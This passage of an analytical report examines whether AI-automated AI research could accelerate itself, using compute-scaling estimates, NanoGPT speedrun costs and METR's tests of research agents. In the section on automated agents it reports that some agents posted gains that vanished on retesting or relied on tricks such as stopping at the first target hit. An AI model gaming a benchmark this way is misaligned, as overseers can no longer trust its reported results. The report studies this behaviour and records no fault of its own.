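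Across existing models, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). If more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more compute, gaining one point takes a 17% increase in efficiency, and doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, as have the number of research staff and the stock of chips, so r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research inputs, is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. With r = 1, the cost of the next point rises as fast as efficiency does, by 17% per point.

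Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration only if each point raises research productivity by more than that. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as

returns to research × research gain per point × 6.5 > 1

With returns of 1, the gain has to exceed 1/6.5 = 0.154, reported as 15%. This rate is continuously compounded and equals a factor of 1.17 per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if the switch had made its research 15% more productive.

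The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain is 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make research almost twelve times as productive.

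At 9% per point, each doubling of efficiency makes research 1.48 times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as much research. If staff and computing power stopped growing and nothing else changed, successive doublings would take 7.6, 10.2 and 13.9 months.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and the value of r is one reason. The table uses their tripling of research effort and replaces only the estimate of algorithmic progress.

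| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Source of the estimate | r | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | used in the calibration | 1 | 15% |
| 6-fold | upper estimate given by Genewein and colleagues | 1.63 | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | a 2026 estimate for all of AI development | 2.10 | 7.3% |

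With the fastest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Estimates of staff growth at leading laboratories range from twofold to threefold a year, and nobody outside the companies knows how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research.

The fourfold productivity gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. In a METR survey of technical workers, the reported gains were between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. The reported gains also cover only people's own work, and research needs computing power too. If labour accounted for a third of research effort, roughly the share of salaries in the cost of training models, a fourfold gain in labour would raise research output only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey about Claude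 Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model.

However, an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. If productivity had doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, the gain would have been 6% per point at first and 19% per point at the end. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

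Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the gain, based on spending. Older studies of the trade-off between training and running models suggest that one ECI point is worth the same as 15% to 30% more AI researchers of the old quality. That gain applies only to the part of research that AI does, so it must be multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. For research as a whole to gain more than 15% per point, that share would have to exceed about half if the gain is 30%, and even a share of 100% would fall just short if the gain is 15%. They found no public data on the share but think it is probably still low, which supports their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

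The figure of 6.5 points assumes better algorithms are exactly as useful as more compute. If the benefit of new algorithms depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would gain fewer points from the same research. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability stops rising once algorithms have outgrown the available compute. In that case, the threshold would rise without limit.

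### What each NanoGPT record cost

All these figures for the cost of a step are inferred from broad trends. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model quickly, documents the individual steps, and METR tried to find out how much work went into them. Two prolific contributors estimated the hours they spent on six records.

| Record | Speedup | Hours of work | Hours per 1% |
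|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |

The effort needed for a 1% improvement varies fourteenfold, and most of the time went into ideas that failed. Record 34's author explored for about 20 hours before finding a promising idea, and record 58's author tried about thirty ideas over three days, and only one worked.

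METR used a language model to estimate the effort behind the other records from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates matched the contributors' own figures poorly. For example, it estimated about 7 hours for record 46, while the contributor remembered 40. After scaling the estimates up to fit the six known cases, METR estimated about 16 hours for each 1% speedup, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

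This cost showed no clear trend as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Taken at face value, this means each step cost about the same as the one before, so q was about 1. If AI could do this research and its research speed rose in proportion to these gains, infinitely many doublings would happen in a finite time, as in Solomonoff's example.

METR doubts that the hours per 1% would stay flat over a wider range, and the evidence covers only one doubling. If the hours rose by half over that doubling and the rough estimates missed it, q would be 1.5 instead of 1. Both contributors told METR that remaining ideas were getting harder to find, while their own tools and intuition were getting better. The flat hours per 1% may therefore reflect both harder problems and more capable researchers, as the chip figures do.

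The full history looks less favourable, because before record 19, in January 2025, a 1% speedup cost only about $200, less than a tenth of the later figure. Most of those early records used techniques that researchers elsewhere had already published. METR estimates that an original idea takes about eight times as much work per 1% as an imported one. Some of the increase in cost therefore came from running out of ideas to borrow, and the earlier figure leaves out the work of the people who first had those ideas. An AI system that starts with many published but unused ideas could show the same pattern, with a quick run of cheap steps followed by much more expensive ones.

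### What automated agents achieved

METR also measured how the cost rises when AI agents do the work alone. Six models started from record 78, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each had five days and could spend up to $10,000 on its own operation and on experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Their scores seemed to improve during the runs, but the gains disappeared when METR retested the programs. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved speedups of about 1.5% and 1%.

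For the newer models, the speedup grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget added a similar gain. The cost of further gains rose much more steeply than it does for human contributors. METR explains the difference with an "apple-picking" model, in which an agent can reach only certain kinds of improvement, like a person picking apples without a ladder. Once it has found those, running it again achieves little.

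An agent can therefore be cheaper than people on a small budget and more expensive on a large one. METR calls the budget at which they cost the same the "expenditure horizon" and estimates it at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The estimates depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people needed $1,000 per 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400.

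In the step model, the steep curve describes an agent that stays the same while it works. Self-improvement replaces the agent after each step, so its cost curve depends on whether the next version can find ideas that the last one couldn't. GPT-5.5 could find improvements that GPT-5 couldn't, but the speedrun doesn't test whether an agent's own discoveries would produce such a successor, because making a very small model train 1% faster does not make GPT-5.5 a better researcher.

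The runs may understate what agents can achieve for a given cost. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. METR thinks a better setup would need far fewer experiments, but doubts that this would raise the maximum speedup. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends.

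Other problems make the agents look better than they were. The competition's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. Some of the rest relied on tricks such as stopping as soon as the model first reached the target score. In earlier runs that started from a much older record, METR found that models had already learned some of the later improvements from their training data. Such runs measure memory as well as research, and would make the early steps look easier than they are.

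Agents have also contributed to official records, usually with people involved. In its earlier analysis, METR describes how a system called Station found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug human contributors had missed for months. The developers of these systems did not publish how much computing power they used or how many attempts failed, so nobody can calculate the cost per step. The same information is missing from other reports of automated gains, including those from AlphaEvolve and "autoresearch", a series of automated experiments that sped up a small language-model project called nanochat. METR warns that such reports favour successes.

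### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Evidence from inside the laboratories shows rising use of AI more clearly than faster research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. METR, however, considers code output difficult to translate into research productivity. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But only four of 18 people surveyed for the model's system card, Anthropic's published assessment, thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

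Capability trends measure results more directly, but growing inputs can hide the rising cost of each step. Suppose r is 1 and research effort triples every year. Efficiency then also triples every year, doubling every 7.6 months, even though each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. If research effort stopped growing and AI gave no extra help, the next two doublings would take 15 and 30 months.

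Growth in training compute makes the rising cost of algorithmic improvements even harder to see. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold, investment in it grows 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency rises at least threefold. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, therefore grows about elevenfold a year. If rising costs halved the pace of algorithmic progress, it would still grow 6.5-fold. At 6.5 ECI points per e-fold increase in effective compute, the index would rise by 12 points a year instead of 16, a slowdown of about a quarter, compared with a half for algorithmic progress.

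A real speed-up would not show that the feedback sustains itself either, because feedback too weak to sustain itself can still accelerate progress, as in Burtsev's scenarios with R below 1. The gain of 9% per point in the calibration gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, and it needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself. If staff and computing power for research keep growing at a constant rate, a loop of strength 0.56 would eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop, and a strength of 0.5 would be enough to double the pace.

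In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of past predictions, gave 8%. Even if the rate tripled, outsiders couldn't tell whether the cause was stronger feedback or higher spending unless they knew how much research effort had grown. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies to publish their spending on researchers, experiments and running AI for research.
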